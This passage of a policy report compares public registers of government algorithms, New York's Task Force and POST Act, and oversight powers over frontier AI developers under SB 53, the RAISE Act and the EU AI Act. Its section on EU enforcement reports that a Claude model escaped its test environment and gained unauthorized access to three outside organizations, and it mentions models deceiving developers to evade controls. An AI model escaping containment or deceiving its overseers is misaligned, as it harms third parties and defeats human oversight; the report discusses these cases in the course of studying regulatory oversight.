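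The dates of first use allow a partial check, because an old tool that appears for the first time must reflect better reporting. But this check can't detect tools that agencies still haven't listed. Of the 58 agencies that took part for 2025, 39 reported no tools, including the Housing Authority and the Department of Buildings. Some of them surely had none to report. New York State has had a similar result with its own agencies. In *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, Zou (2026) found that only 13 of about 100 had publicly reported AI that could directly affect the public.

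### The State Comptroller's audits

The best outside evidence on how complete the city's list is comes from a 2023 audit by the office of State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli, which separately audited Local Law 144. The 2023 audit examined AI at four agencies (children's services, police, education and buildings) from January 2019 to November 2022, mostly before Local Law 35 replaced the earlier executive order.

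Agencies left some tools out of their reports, and the city left others off its published list. According to City & State's *State comptroller*, agencies reported 23 tools to the city for 2020, but the city published only 16. The Department of Probation, for example, reported some tools, and the city then advised that it didn't need to disclose them. Tools in pilot phases could also go undisclosed, and the Department of Education hadn't reported Teach to One 360, which uses AI to create personalized lesson plans. That program isn't among the seven tools the schools listed for 2025 either, though they may no longer use it.

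The Department of Buildings told the auditors that it didn't use AI. But it let approved facade inspectors, who check buildings' outer walls for defects, use AI in their work. It didn't consider itself responsible for overseeing that use, so it had no records of which tools they used. When Gutiérrez raised this at the 2024 hearing, Foard replied that only the department could explain its decision. The department's zero for 2025 may be correct under the law, but the public still has no way of knowing which inspections relied on AI.

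The auditors also found that none of the four agencies had a formal policy for tracking its tools' purposes or results. Only children's services kept detailed records. The police said that a federal standards institute had evaluated their facial recognition software, but the auditors saw no evidence that the department had reviewed the evaluation or decided what accuracy it would accept. If the register had a field for accuracy, an agency in that position would have little to enter.

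In 2023, DiNapoli's office recommended that the city adopt a unified framework for AI, identify the gaps in existing policy, and put effective policies in place. In a follow-up dated August 27, 2026, it found that the city had only partially implemented each of the three recommendations. Smart Cities Dive reported that the technology office had still not finished its requirements for approving AI tools, ensuring data quality, monitoring accuracy and bias, or defining acceptable use.

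The city had made some progress, including definitions of AI, preliminary guidance on generative AI, a steering committee and the beginnings of a risk-assessment process. But agencies took part in those assessments voluntarily, and the city still relied on them to report their own tools. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* quotes DiNapoli as saying the city "still does not maintain a complete inventory of AI tools." The technology office replied that its March report had documented a record number of tools. Both can be true, since a list can grow every year and still be incomplete. To find missing tools, the city would need to compare the list with records that agencies keep for other reasons, such as contracts, software licenses or payment records.

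### The Amsterdam and Helsinki registers

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched their registers together in September 2020, though no law required them to. The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed them within weeks. He liked that they treated AI as an ordinary public utility and that other services and cities could easily join. He also argued that a register could do good even if nobody read it, because officials who know someone might be watching will think harder about what they use.

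*Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) replied that the registers had only eight entries between them. Helsinki's five were mainly chatbots. Amsterdam's three covered parking control, sorting complaints about public spaces, and estimating which homes were being illegally rented to tourists. Neither city listed anything from welfare or policing, where algorithms had done some of the worst harm in the Netherlands, and Cath and Jansen doubted that either ever would. While they were finishing their article, two entries disappeared from the front page of Amsterdam's register without explanation, including one for a system that monitored social distancing during the pandemic.

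Cath and Jansen were judging registers less than a year old, and the Dutch effort has grown since then. Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026) credits Amsterdam with helping to inspire a national register, which by April 2026 held more than 1,300 algorithms from over 500 government bodies. Cath and Jansen's prediction about welfare was also too pessimistic for at least one city. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied an unnamed Dutch city that lists 18 algorithms in use. One of them, which the city labels high-risk, helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. It applies written legal rules, so New York's guidance would probably have kept it off New York's list.

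The Dutch entry is also fuller than the New York one. It includes the legal articles behind the program, the caseworker's role, the complaints procedure, and the fact that the city has assessed the effects on privacy and fundamental rights. But when de Troya and colleagues asked eight people from the city's staff, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups to map the system, the participants identified dangers that the entry alone would not have revealed, including that people might be unable to contest a wrong decision. The group was small, but its members knew far more about such systems than most residents do.

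Other Dutch findings support the earlier criticism. Gemeente.nu reported that municipalities had failed to register high-risk algorithms, such as those for detecting fraud, and that joining the national register was voluntary. It also reported that Amsterdam's own auditors had found the city lacked a good overview of the algorithms it used and had properly examined only one for fairness. Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group, reviewed the ten largest Dutch municipalities and judged their public information on algorithms inadequate. It had to request the impact assessments under freedom-of-information law, and all but two of the cities missed the legal deadline for a decision.

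As another check, Das and Guha compared the Dutch national register with a separate European collection of government AI projects. The national register had 1,507 records and the European collection had 168 for the Netherlands, but the researchers could confirm only nine matches. Different names, dates and definitions probably explain many of the failures to match, but someone who relied on either list would still have an incomplete picture.

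Floridi's argument about being watched also has some support. De Troya and colleagues cite research finding that filling in a register pushes organizations to take stock of their algorithms and the risks. So a register may be worth having mainly for its effect on the people who write it. They also note a proposal to write registers for ombudsmen, auditors and watchdogs instead of the general public, because those readers can understand technical detail and act on it.

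### What frontier developers have to report

Frontier developers' reports about themselves go to several different readers.

| Document | Main contents | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 safety framework | How a large developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk | The public |
| SB 53 transparency report | Basic facts about a new frontier model and, from large developers, risk assessments and results | The public |
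| SB 53 internal-use summary | A large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| EU code framework and model report | How the developer manages systemic risk, and why it considers a particular model safe enough to release | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities and what precautions follow. It must also cover how the company uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft, responds to safety incidents and handles risks from internal use. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with the reasons for the change.

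The transparency report, which a developer must also publish for a substantially modified frontier model, gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. These basic contents are modest and resemble a New York register entry. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A comparable rule in New York would have required the children's services agency to publish how its model performed on those 205,241 test observations.

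However, the developer chooses the tests and decides what result would be worrying, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard for either. A company could set its threshold for concern so high that none of its models comes near it, publish that threshold, and still comply with the law. Outsiders could at least read the threshold and object to it, which is more than residents can do with a tool that a city agency never lists.

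Large developers must also send summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they propose. These are the only regular reports under the law that would cover a powerful model before its release. The public cannot obtain them because the law exempts them from California's public records rules. The Office of Emergency Services must protect their confidentiality, but the law doesn't require it to check whether they are accurate.

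SB 53 does not require an outsider to verify a framework or transparency report before a model comes out. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban gives companies a reason to be careful about what they write, but it works less well against omissions, because somebody has to suspect that something is missing.

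In the EU, developers can show that they meet the AI Act's requirements by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way. All signatories must keep standard documentation on each model and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Companies that build products on a model get a shorter version of its documentation.

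For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also send the AI Office its safety framework and a detailed model report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the risks the developer identified, the tests it ran, its precautions and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Developers publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may see little of them.

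European officials therefore receive more information than California's do, but Californians have a stronger right to read some of what companies report. A confidential report can be franker because the company isn't also writing for customers and competitors. But its value depends on whether the office receiving it has staff who can spot weak or missing tests. Outside researchers can do some of that checking for free if the report is public and includes enough detail.

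### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure that detail since 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. Outsiders write the questions. A company that discloses nothing on a question gets no credit for it, whereas an agency that lists nothing under Local Law 35 still counts as compliant.

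The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in December 2025. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition, and the next two, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored 72 and 66. Among the best-known frontier developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

The fall doesn't prove that every company became more secretive, because the researchers also changed the index for 2025. They revised the questions, adding some on how developers acquire data and monitor use, and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. All three scored below the average. But IBM's result shows that a company could still answer nearly all of the revised questions.

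The 2025 scores also date from just before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show whether the law has helped. It might not raise them much, because it requires developers to disclose little of what the index measures. In the index, companies were most secretive about their training data, the effects of their models after release, and training compute. SB 53 does not require developers to publish training compute, even though that figure determines whether the law covers a model.

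## Powers to demand information and the cooperation of agencies

Checking a register entry or a developer's report requires access to the system behind it. New York's ADS Task Force had no legal right to that access, and the city gave it almost none for most of its 18 months.

### The Task Force's requests for examples

Local Law 49 let the mayor choose the task force's members and chairs. By the time of the final report, all three chairs were city officials, from the Mayor's Office of Operations, the Mayor's Office of Data Analytics and the Commission on Human Rights. Six agencies also had seats, including some that ran the software in question.

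This arrangement could have helped, since an official who attends the meetings can explain a tool without a formal demand. But nothing obliged the officials to explain anything. The law, as reprinted by the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, protected proprietary information and did not require any disclosure that would break another law, interfere with police operations or compromise public safety. The mayor or the chair could also keep members out of a meeting if such information might come up.

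The Council had considered a stronger version. Richardson describes a draft from the autumn of 2017 that would have made the mayor publish a list of every automated decision system the agencies used and the purpose of each. The city would also have had to explain how it would release technical information about each system, or why it couldn't. The Council dropped these requirements in December and kept only the Task Force. According to Richardson, no official said at the time that listing the city's systems would be outside the Task Force's job.

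The members then drew up their own questionnaire, the "ADS Card," which asked the people who built or operated a system for specific details about it. The idea came from academic work on short standard documents, such as "model cards," that describe a model's purpose, training data and performance. An agency could have filled in a card without handing over source code, and the members could have used the cards to compare systems as different as a school-matching program and a fire-risk score.

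The city had the Task Force abandon the cards at the start of 2019. That April, two Task Force members, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, a researcher at Microsoft and Cornell, told the City Council that the reasons "remain unclear." Their written statement, *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019), is the best contemporary account of what the members had received by then. They wrote that despite numerous requests, the city had "not identified even a single system." The day before the hearing, officials had suggested that they might provide two examples, but gave no date.

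The members had received briefings on subjects such as the city's administrative courts, purchasing rules and privacy procedures. These would help someone understand how a resident appeals a decision or how an agency buys software, but not whether a particular risk score was accurate.

At the same hearing, Jeff Thamkittikasem, who chaired the Task Force, testified that the city did not plan to produce a list of systems for the members or the public. Instead, the chairs intended to develop criteria for what counted as an ADS, the question already in dispute. Stoyanovich and Barocas asked the Council to press the city for examples and, if it still refused, to amend the law to give members legal authority to request them. In *Open Algorithms Law* (2019), Janet Haven and Andrew Selbst of the research institute Data & Society similarly called on the Council to make sure the Task Force could see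 details of the systems that specific agencies were using.

The Council did not give the members that authority. It could also have demanded the information itself, since the City Charter lets its committees require witnesses to testify and produce documents. Instead, outsiders supplied some of the information. A week after the hearing, the AI Now Institute published a chart of city systems compiled from press reports and other public documents. On April 30, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019), members confirmed at a public forum that they still had no list from the city.

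### The city's reasons and the replies

Officials cited privacy and security concerns. Some agency information is sensitive. A child-protection model uses families' histories, and a detailed account of a fraud detector could help people evade it. Stoyanovich and Barocas accepted that such concerns could justify limits on disclosure, but not a blanket refusal. The members had to know roughly what a system did, and what harm disclosure might cause, before they could recommend what the public should see. Their point is persuasive because most of what they wanted was basic information, such as the name and purpose of a school-matching program, which would not expose any child's records.

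The city also wanted lawyers to review any example before the Task Force saw it. In its final report, the Task Force described a split among its members. Some strongly believed they needed to see some or all of the systems in use. Others worried about identifying systems under such a wide definition, and about whether the law allowed agencies to share the details. The city eventually approved a legal review procedure, which let the members examine their four agency examples.

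The four examples gave the members some information, but agencies strongly influenced what the members learned from them. Meredith Whittaker told The Verge (2019) that the presentations "felt more like pitches or endorsements." An agency presenting its own tool has little reason to dwell on cases the tool got wrong. To find those cases, the members would have needed error rates or complaints, or at least the right to question the staff who used the tool.

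The Task Force was also short of time. Its 17 members and three chairs all volunteered on top of other jobs, and the final report describes how hard it was to coordinate them. That reasonably explains slow meetings, but it is a weak reason for withholding a list, because reading a list takes less time than debating hypothetical systems. Stoyanovich and Barocas had asked the Council to extend the deadline if the city needed longer to collect the information.

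Albert Fox Cahn gave the harshest account in his Fast Company essay. He described delays followed by "outright denials" in the spring of 2019, and claimed that the city already had model cards for dozens of systems and withheld them. If that is true, officials dropped the members' questionnaire when they already had answers to many of its questions.

A city spokesman disputed his account in a statement quoted in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn*. The spokesman said Cahn had represented his former employer at only three of several dozen meetings and events, and accused him of completely misrepresenting the process. Cahn had stopped attending in January 2019, so he didn't witness the spring refusals as a participant. But the quoted statement did not address the model cards, and the city did not answer a separate question about why it had provided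 no catalog. Cahn's account also matches that of Stoyanovich and Barocas on the central point, and they were still members when they testified.

The claim about dozens of model cards remains unproven, but the city could probably have produced some kind of list, since agencies reported 23 tools for 2020, the year after the Task Force finished.

Even the material that the members did receive has stayed out of public view. In 2021 the journalist Todd Feathers requested the briefing documents that 12 city agencies and offices had given the Task Force. *NYC ADS Task Force briefing documents* (Feathers, 2021) shows that the mayor's office extended its deadline 17 times, usually because of the volume of requests. The last extension ran to May 2024, and the request page still has no files.

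### The police and the POST Act

The police department had another reason to withhold information, since criminals might use it. It had also delayed giving documents to a group with a legal right to them. The Brennan Center for Justice requested records on the department's predictive policing software, which estimates where crime is likely to happen. The department refused, and refused again on appeal, so the center sued. According to testimony by Ángel Díaz, one of the center's lawyers, in the AI Now Institute's *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019), the center needed a little over a year to get a court order for many of the records, and the police took almost another year to hand over some of them. Even then, the center did not fully understand how the system worked.

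Few residents could afford two years of litigation to learn about one piece of software. The City Council passed the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act in June 2020 to make the police disclose such information routinely. Richardson recounts that police officials had fought an earlier version in 2017 and suggested that complying with it would "help criminals and terrorists."

The act requires the police department to publish an "impact and use policy" for its surveillance technologies. Each policy describes what the technology can do, the rules and restrictions on its use, and any way the policy might affect protected groups unequally. The department had until January 2021 to publish drafts for the technologies it already had, and must publish a draft at least 90 days before it uses a new technology. The police inspector general, whose office is part of the city's Department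 of Investigation, audits each year whether the police follow their own policies.

The department published 36 policies, including ones for license plate readers, a database of criminal groups and tools for analyzing social networks. None of these three appears in the department's Local Law 35 entries for 2025. The two sets of documents use different definitions and date from different years, but a law that named surveillance technology led the department to disclose information that a general law on algorithms did not.

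The inspector general's first review, reported in the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report* (2022), found that the police had largely complied with the act's requirements on publishing policies. But many of the policies were too vague for the inspector general to carry out the audit that the act also required.

The more general a policy is, the harder it is to violate. Suppose a policy allows officers to share license plate data with "other agencies" where the law permits, and an auditor finds that the police sent a month of records to an agency in another state. The auditor cannot call this a violation, because the policy doesn't name the agencies that may receive data or limit how much they may have. The actual policies used much of the same wording for different technologies, and did not clearly identify which outside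 agencies could get the data or how long the police would keep it.

The act's wording caused part of the trouble. It required policies to cover the unequal effects of the *policy*, though the council presumably cared about those of the *technology*. A policy might apply the same rules to everyone while the facial recognition software it governs makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. Only five of the 36 policies went beyond what the act required and discussed the technology's effects.

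The police also grouped related tools under one policy. They told the inspector general that they were short of time, that many of the tools worked in the same way, and that the act did not require an inventory of every technology. The inspector general read the act as requiring a separate policy for each technology. The police position makes some sense, because residents would gain little from ten nearly identical documents about ten models of camera. But grouping let the department decide which tools were similar enough to share a policy, and therefore whether the public heard about a new one.

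In 2023, the NYPD introduced five technologies, including a remotely operated robot called Digidog. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024) reviewed how the NYPD's policies covered all five. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, grouping technologies together had let the NYPD deploy a new version of Digidog without public disclosure. City & State (2024) reported that, after similar findings in 2022, the NYPD had defended its new tools as "enhancements" of technologies that existing policies already covered. Jerome Greco of the Legal Aid Society replied that the NYPD was continuing to violate the act.

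The inspector general's second review led to seven recommendations. Jocelyn Strauber, who headed the Department of Investigation, told the Council that the police had accepted five, including writing a new policy for Digidog and grouping only tools that were sufficiently similar (citymeetings.nyc, 2025). The police rejected the other two, which went beyond what the act required. One was that each policy provide for tracking how officers used the technology, and the other was that it identify the technology's potential impact on protected groups.

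Unlike the Task Force, the inspector general could investigate. The office interviewed police officials, compared the policies with those of other cities and published its disagreements. The police changed some practices as a result. Across all subjects, they accepted 21 of the office's 24 recommendations from 2024, according to the NYC Government Publications Portal. But the office failed to persuade them on the two points that the act did not address.

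The Council amended the act in 2025 to deal with some of these problems. The changes require separate policies for distinct technologies and entitle the Department of Investigation to an itemized list of the surveillance technologies the police use. The Task Force had spent months requesting a similar list. The police still compile it, but an investigator who finds an unlisted tool can now ask why it was left out.

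### Access to frontier developers

Governments that oversee frontier developers have very different rights to see what the companies are doing.

| Overseer | What it can get | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| EU's AI Office | Documents, further information and access to models | The European Commission can impose a fine |
| California | Reports specified in SB 53, and evidence through an investigation | The attorney general can sue |
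| New York State, from January 1, 2027 | Reports specified in the RAISE Act and its regulations | The attorney general can sue |
| UK and US testing institutes | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | The institute goes without |

The EU has the strongest powers on this list. Two articles of the AI Act set them out, and officials have been able to use them since August 2, 2026. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand the documentation that the act requires a provider to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading answer.

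Article 92 also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, either when the documents leave doubt about whether a provider has complied or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It can also bring in independent experts. Officials could use this power to run their own tests and compare the results with the owner's description of the system, which is what a register provides.

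Detailed rules for these evaluations took effect on August 10. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they cover the technical means of access a provider must grant, the choice of experts and the protection of confidential information. The type of access matters because an evaluator who can send a model only a few hundred questions through its public interface may miss behavior that would be obvious with more time or with the safeguards turned off.

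Before August the EU also had to rely on consent. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, for example, but was not required to. According to Agence Europe, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said companies would have to answer information requests and, where necessary, give access to their models once the AI Office had its full powers.

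The office began with requests for documents, sending the first formal ones on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and the Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that Virkkunen said some developers had received no request because they were already in close dialogue with officials. Skipping those developers is a reasonable way to save effort, but outsiders can't tell whether a company received no request because it cooperated well or because nobody had looked at it closely.

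### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 were the first serious test of these powers. One was the Hugging Face breach. In the other, according to Anthropic, a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

Both companies first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as reported in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). New York's Task Force could not make formal requests like these, so when the city failed to provide examples, the members could only ask again or complain to the Council.

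In a speech in Dublin on October 14, Virkkunen said that the office's requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She didn't name the companies. One security question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Test logs and a demonstration would be better evidence of this than a written answer, because a company might sincerely believe its environment is secure until a model escapes from it.

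On December 6, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organizations based in the EU. Citing Bloomberg, she wrote that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The companies have answered so far, but it is harder to determine whether the AI Act applies to what happened.

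The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. If they are right, the Commission may be able to demand information about models that companies sell but have little authority over the testing in which those models first become dangerous.

The opposing argument is that providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risk, and that failing to contain a model during internal research can mean the provider failed to do so adequately. People familiar with the Commission's plans described this possibility to Bloomberg. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offense among the risks these providers must address. It would be strange for that duty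 to begin only after a model has shown it can escape and hack other companies. Still, the exemption's wording is broad, and a court could follow that wording over an argument based on the act's purpose.

The European Commission says its scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on October 9. The panel can formally alert the office to a systemic risk, and an alert is one of the grounds for an evaluation under Article 92. If the office decides that written answers aren't enough, it could therefore ask for access to a model, though this would raise the same question about versions the companies have never released.

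### What California and New York can demand

The state laws depend mostly on companies sending information without being asked. Under SB 53, a frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

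These duties help only when an event fits the law's description. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face breach apparently injured nobody, so a company's model could hack another business without the company having to report it under that heading. SB 53 also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to prompt it.

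SB 53 has no counterpart to Article 92, so California officials can't use it to access a model and run their own tests. The attorney general can subpoena documents under powers that predate the law, but only when investigating a suspected violation. The law tries to make violations easier to detect by protecting certain employees who report serious dangers and requiring large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees who know that a test went badly may therefore be California's best source of information about a model.

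New York State's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline when it takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). The journal also notes that the Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules for developers, though with narrower authority than the bill's sponsors wanted. The department could use those rules to specify what a useful report contains, as New York City's technology office did when it expanded the Local Law 35 form to 18 items.

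The 72 hours start only when the company determines that an incident happened. If a model escapes on Monday and engineers need until Friday to establish what it did, a report the following Monday would still be on time. Some delay is unavoidable, since an immediate report would contain mostly guesses, but the rule also gives more time to a company that investigates slowly.

Either state could lose some of its powers. The law firm Mintz (2026) notes that a December 2025 White House executive order called on the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" federal policy.

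### Voluntary testing agreements

The UK and US governments have mostly gained access to frontier models by asking for it. Each set up an institute to study the risks of advanced AI, now called the AI Security Institute in the UK and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US. In August 2024 the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would let it test major new models before and after their release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, and published the findings.

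This was already better access than the Task Force had, because the institutes' own staff could probe the models instead of watching a presentation. The companies had reasons to agree. The institutes employ specialists in areas like cyberattacks and biological weapons, some of whom can draw on secret government knowledge. A developer may also learn of a dangerous flaw before its customers do. An agreement can also take effect much faster than a law.

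But the developer decides when to hand over a model, which version to provide and how long testing can last before the planned release. The institutes acknowledged in their 2024 reports that they had limited time and resources. The agreements give them no power to delay a release if they find a problem. Private evaluators such as METR, which reviewed internal data from Anthropic in 2026, also depend on the developer's consent.

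A company that refuses to cooperate breaks no law, though it loses the institute's advice and perhaps some public trust. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading developers had not given the UK institute access to models before release, months after companies had backed such testing at an international summit in England. The institute could only keep negotiating, and it had to consider that public criticism might make other developers less willing to cooperate.

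SB 53 makes a refusal slightly more visible. If a large developer's transparency report lists no government institute among its outside evaluators, readers can ask why, although the developer doesn't have to disclose that it turned one down. For a model sold in Europe, the AI Office could use Article 92 to demand access that the company had refused elsewhere. That would not give British or American officials the results, but it would make it harder for the company to refuse everyone.

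### The City Council hearing of October 2026

New York City has no law that lets it inspect a frontier model, so its Council questioned developers at a public hearing. On October 5, 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google appeared before the Council's Committee of the Whole, which includes every member. Jumaane Williams, the city's elected Public Advocate, asked them which safeguard they would resist most, and why. The New York City Public Advocate's *NYC Public Advocate Questions A.I. Industry Leaders About Dangers and Safeguards* (2026) suggests that lawmakers should aim for that safeguard.

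The question is clever because an honest answer would show the Council which rule the companies expect to cost them most. But a rule's cost to a company is a poor measure of its benefit to the public, and a prepared witness can answer in generalities. A hearing works better for getting companies to commit to a public position than for finding out how well they contain their models. To assess containment, officials would need test records and people who can interpret them.

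The city has more leverage as a customer. Williams called for greater oversight of the city's contracts with technology vendors. Richardson had been more specific in 2019, telling Nextgov that New York should buy only from firms willing to disclose how their technology works, how agencies will use it and whom it could harm. This approach could cover a frontier model that an agency uses to answer residents' questions, but not one that a developer is still testing internally.

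## Trade secrets, security and redaction

A right to see a system is worth little if the owner can withhold anything it calls secret. New York's City Council mostly gave in on secrecy in 2017. In under four months, its first bill on algorithms went from requiring almost complete openness to requiring none.

### How the disclosure duty disappeared

James Vacca's original bill would have required disclosure of source code. The milder autumn draft, which included a public list of systems, would have let the city withhold technical information if it published detailed reasons. According to Richardson, an amended bill on December 7 dropped every disclosure requirement. The Council passed it four days later, 47 to 0.

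The autumn draft deserved more support because it already allowed for trade secrets. An agency with a reluctant vendor could have kept the code private if it named the system and publicly explained the problem. But the mayor's office rejected any mandatory reporting because it would reveal proprietary information, according to the legal scholar Julia Powles, whose criticism appears in InfoQ's *New York Creates Task Force to Examine Automated Decision Making*. A competitor would probably gain little from learning that the Fire Department ranks buildings by risk.

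Opponents had better arguments against the original bill. City officials told the Council in October that it would be hard to carry out, could expose the city's computers to attack and might let people "game" city services. Technology companies worried they would have to disclose proprietary information.

The companies had a point about software the city had bought. A vendor that sells one scoring program to fifty cities could lose its advantage if one city posts the code, and a city can't simply ignore a contract that promises confidentiality. But some of the software had no outside vendor. The medical examiner's office had developed its own DNA program, and the children's services agency had built its own risk model.

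Hacking was a reasonable worry too. Published code can show an attacker where a program fails to check what a user types, or reveal a password that a programmer left in a file. Agencies would have had to clean up their code first, and some old systems might never have been safe to publish. On the other hand, outside programmers find and report flaws in public code. These risks are not a reason to hide what a system is for.

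Whether people can game a system depends on what they would have to change. If a benefits office checks only claims above $5,000, applicants who know this can claim $4,999. If a landlord learns that missing sprinklers raise a building's fire score and installs some, the city benefits because the building is safer. A parent can't change a history of earlier child-protection reports. The method behind the high-school match generally rewards families for listing programs in their true order of preference, so explaining it may discourage them from trying to game it. The risk of gaming justified keeping some fraud and policing thresholds private, but not dropping disclosure for everything else.

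### What source code would have shown

Vacca's bill might still have disappointed its supporters, because source code can reveal little about how a machine-learning system reaches its results. When people write a program's rules by hand, the code contains most of what an outsider needs to check them. A programmer could read a benefits calculation and notice that it uses the wrong income limit. With machine learning, the code may contain only an instruction to multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results. The weights come from training data and are often stored in a separate file.

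A risk score might have two inputs, the number of earlier reports about a family and the number of young children at home. Family A has three reports and one young child, while family B has one report and three young children. If each report counts for 2 points and each child for 1, A scores 7 and B scores 5. If the weights are swapped, A scores 5 and B scores 7. The code is the same with either set of weights, so a parent could read all of it without learning which family the agency would look at more closely.

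Even with the weights, an outsider couldn't tell how often the score was wrong without past scores and information about what happened to the families afterwards. The bill's provision for public testing would have helped somewhat by letting residents change one input at a time and see how the score changed, but it wouldn't have given them outcomes to compare with the scores.

### The exemption for proprietary information

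Local Law 49 let officials withhold proprietary information from the Task Force, but its text, the New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017), never defines "proprietary." An agency that called information proprietary did not have to show that disclosure would hurt anyone, give written reasons or defend them before a neutral person. The law also asked the Task Force to recommend how the public could "meaningfully assess" each system, with technical information available "where appropriate," so the members had to suggest what should stay secret without seeing most of the information agencies could withhold.

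New York's public-records statute, the Freedom of Information Law, is stricter with agencies. If someone challenges a refusal, the agency must persuade a judge that an exemption applies. For business information, it must show that the records are trade secrets or that releasing them would substantially injure a company's competitive position. Residents could still request records under this statute after Local Law 49 passed. But Local Law 49 let agencies refuse the Task Force it created more easily than they could refuse a member of the public.

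### Forty-two requests in 23 states

Such requests also fail for reasons other than secrecy claims. *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018) reports the results of 42 public-records requests that the law professors Brauneis and Goodman filed in 23 states. They wanted to know what policy choices six predictive programs contained and how well each program worked. The programs included tools for bail decisions, child protection and policing.

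Almost no one could supply this information. The main exception was Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which provided both the model it used to screen reports of child neglect and abuse and a substantial account of how the model was developed. The county had developed the model with university researchers instead of buying a finished product.

Some of the other agencies cited trade secrets or confidentiality agreements, and some courts said the records law didn't cover courts. But Brauneis and Goodman concluded that trade secrecy, though often claimed too broadly, was not the biggest obstacle. Many agencies had never written down what they wanted the software to achieve or checked whether it did. Vendors had often not shared the details of how they developed it, and the agencies hadn't insisted.

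Six well-known programs are not a representative sample, and a poor reply sometimes means only that the records office was overworked. The finding still matters for anyone drafting a law, because abolishing the trade-secret exemption would not help the public obtain test reports that were never written. The two professors wanted governments to create records covering, among other things, a program's goal, the data its designers left out, their main policy choices and the results of any validation. They thought agencies could usually provide all this without releasing code.

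### What two judges obtained

The Brennan Center's lawsuit over predictive policing shows what happens to secrecy claims when a judge can examine them. According to the New York Supreme Court (2017), a trial court despite its name, the center's June 2016 request included purchase agreements, emails with vendors, the data that went into the software and information about how the police used its output. In a brief posted by the Brennan Center for Justice, the police acknowledged finding agreements with three vendors and argued that exemptions justified redacting or withholding some of the records.

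On December 22, 2017, the judge granted part of the center's petition. According to an affirmation by the city's lawyer, NYPD (2018), the police had 45 days to hand over emails with vendors, after blacking out Social Security and telephone numbers. They also had to provide the software's output since the program began, except for the most recent six months. For other records, the judge ordered new searches or asked to read the documents privately.

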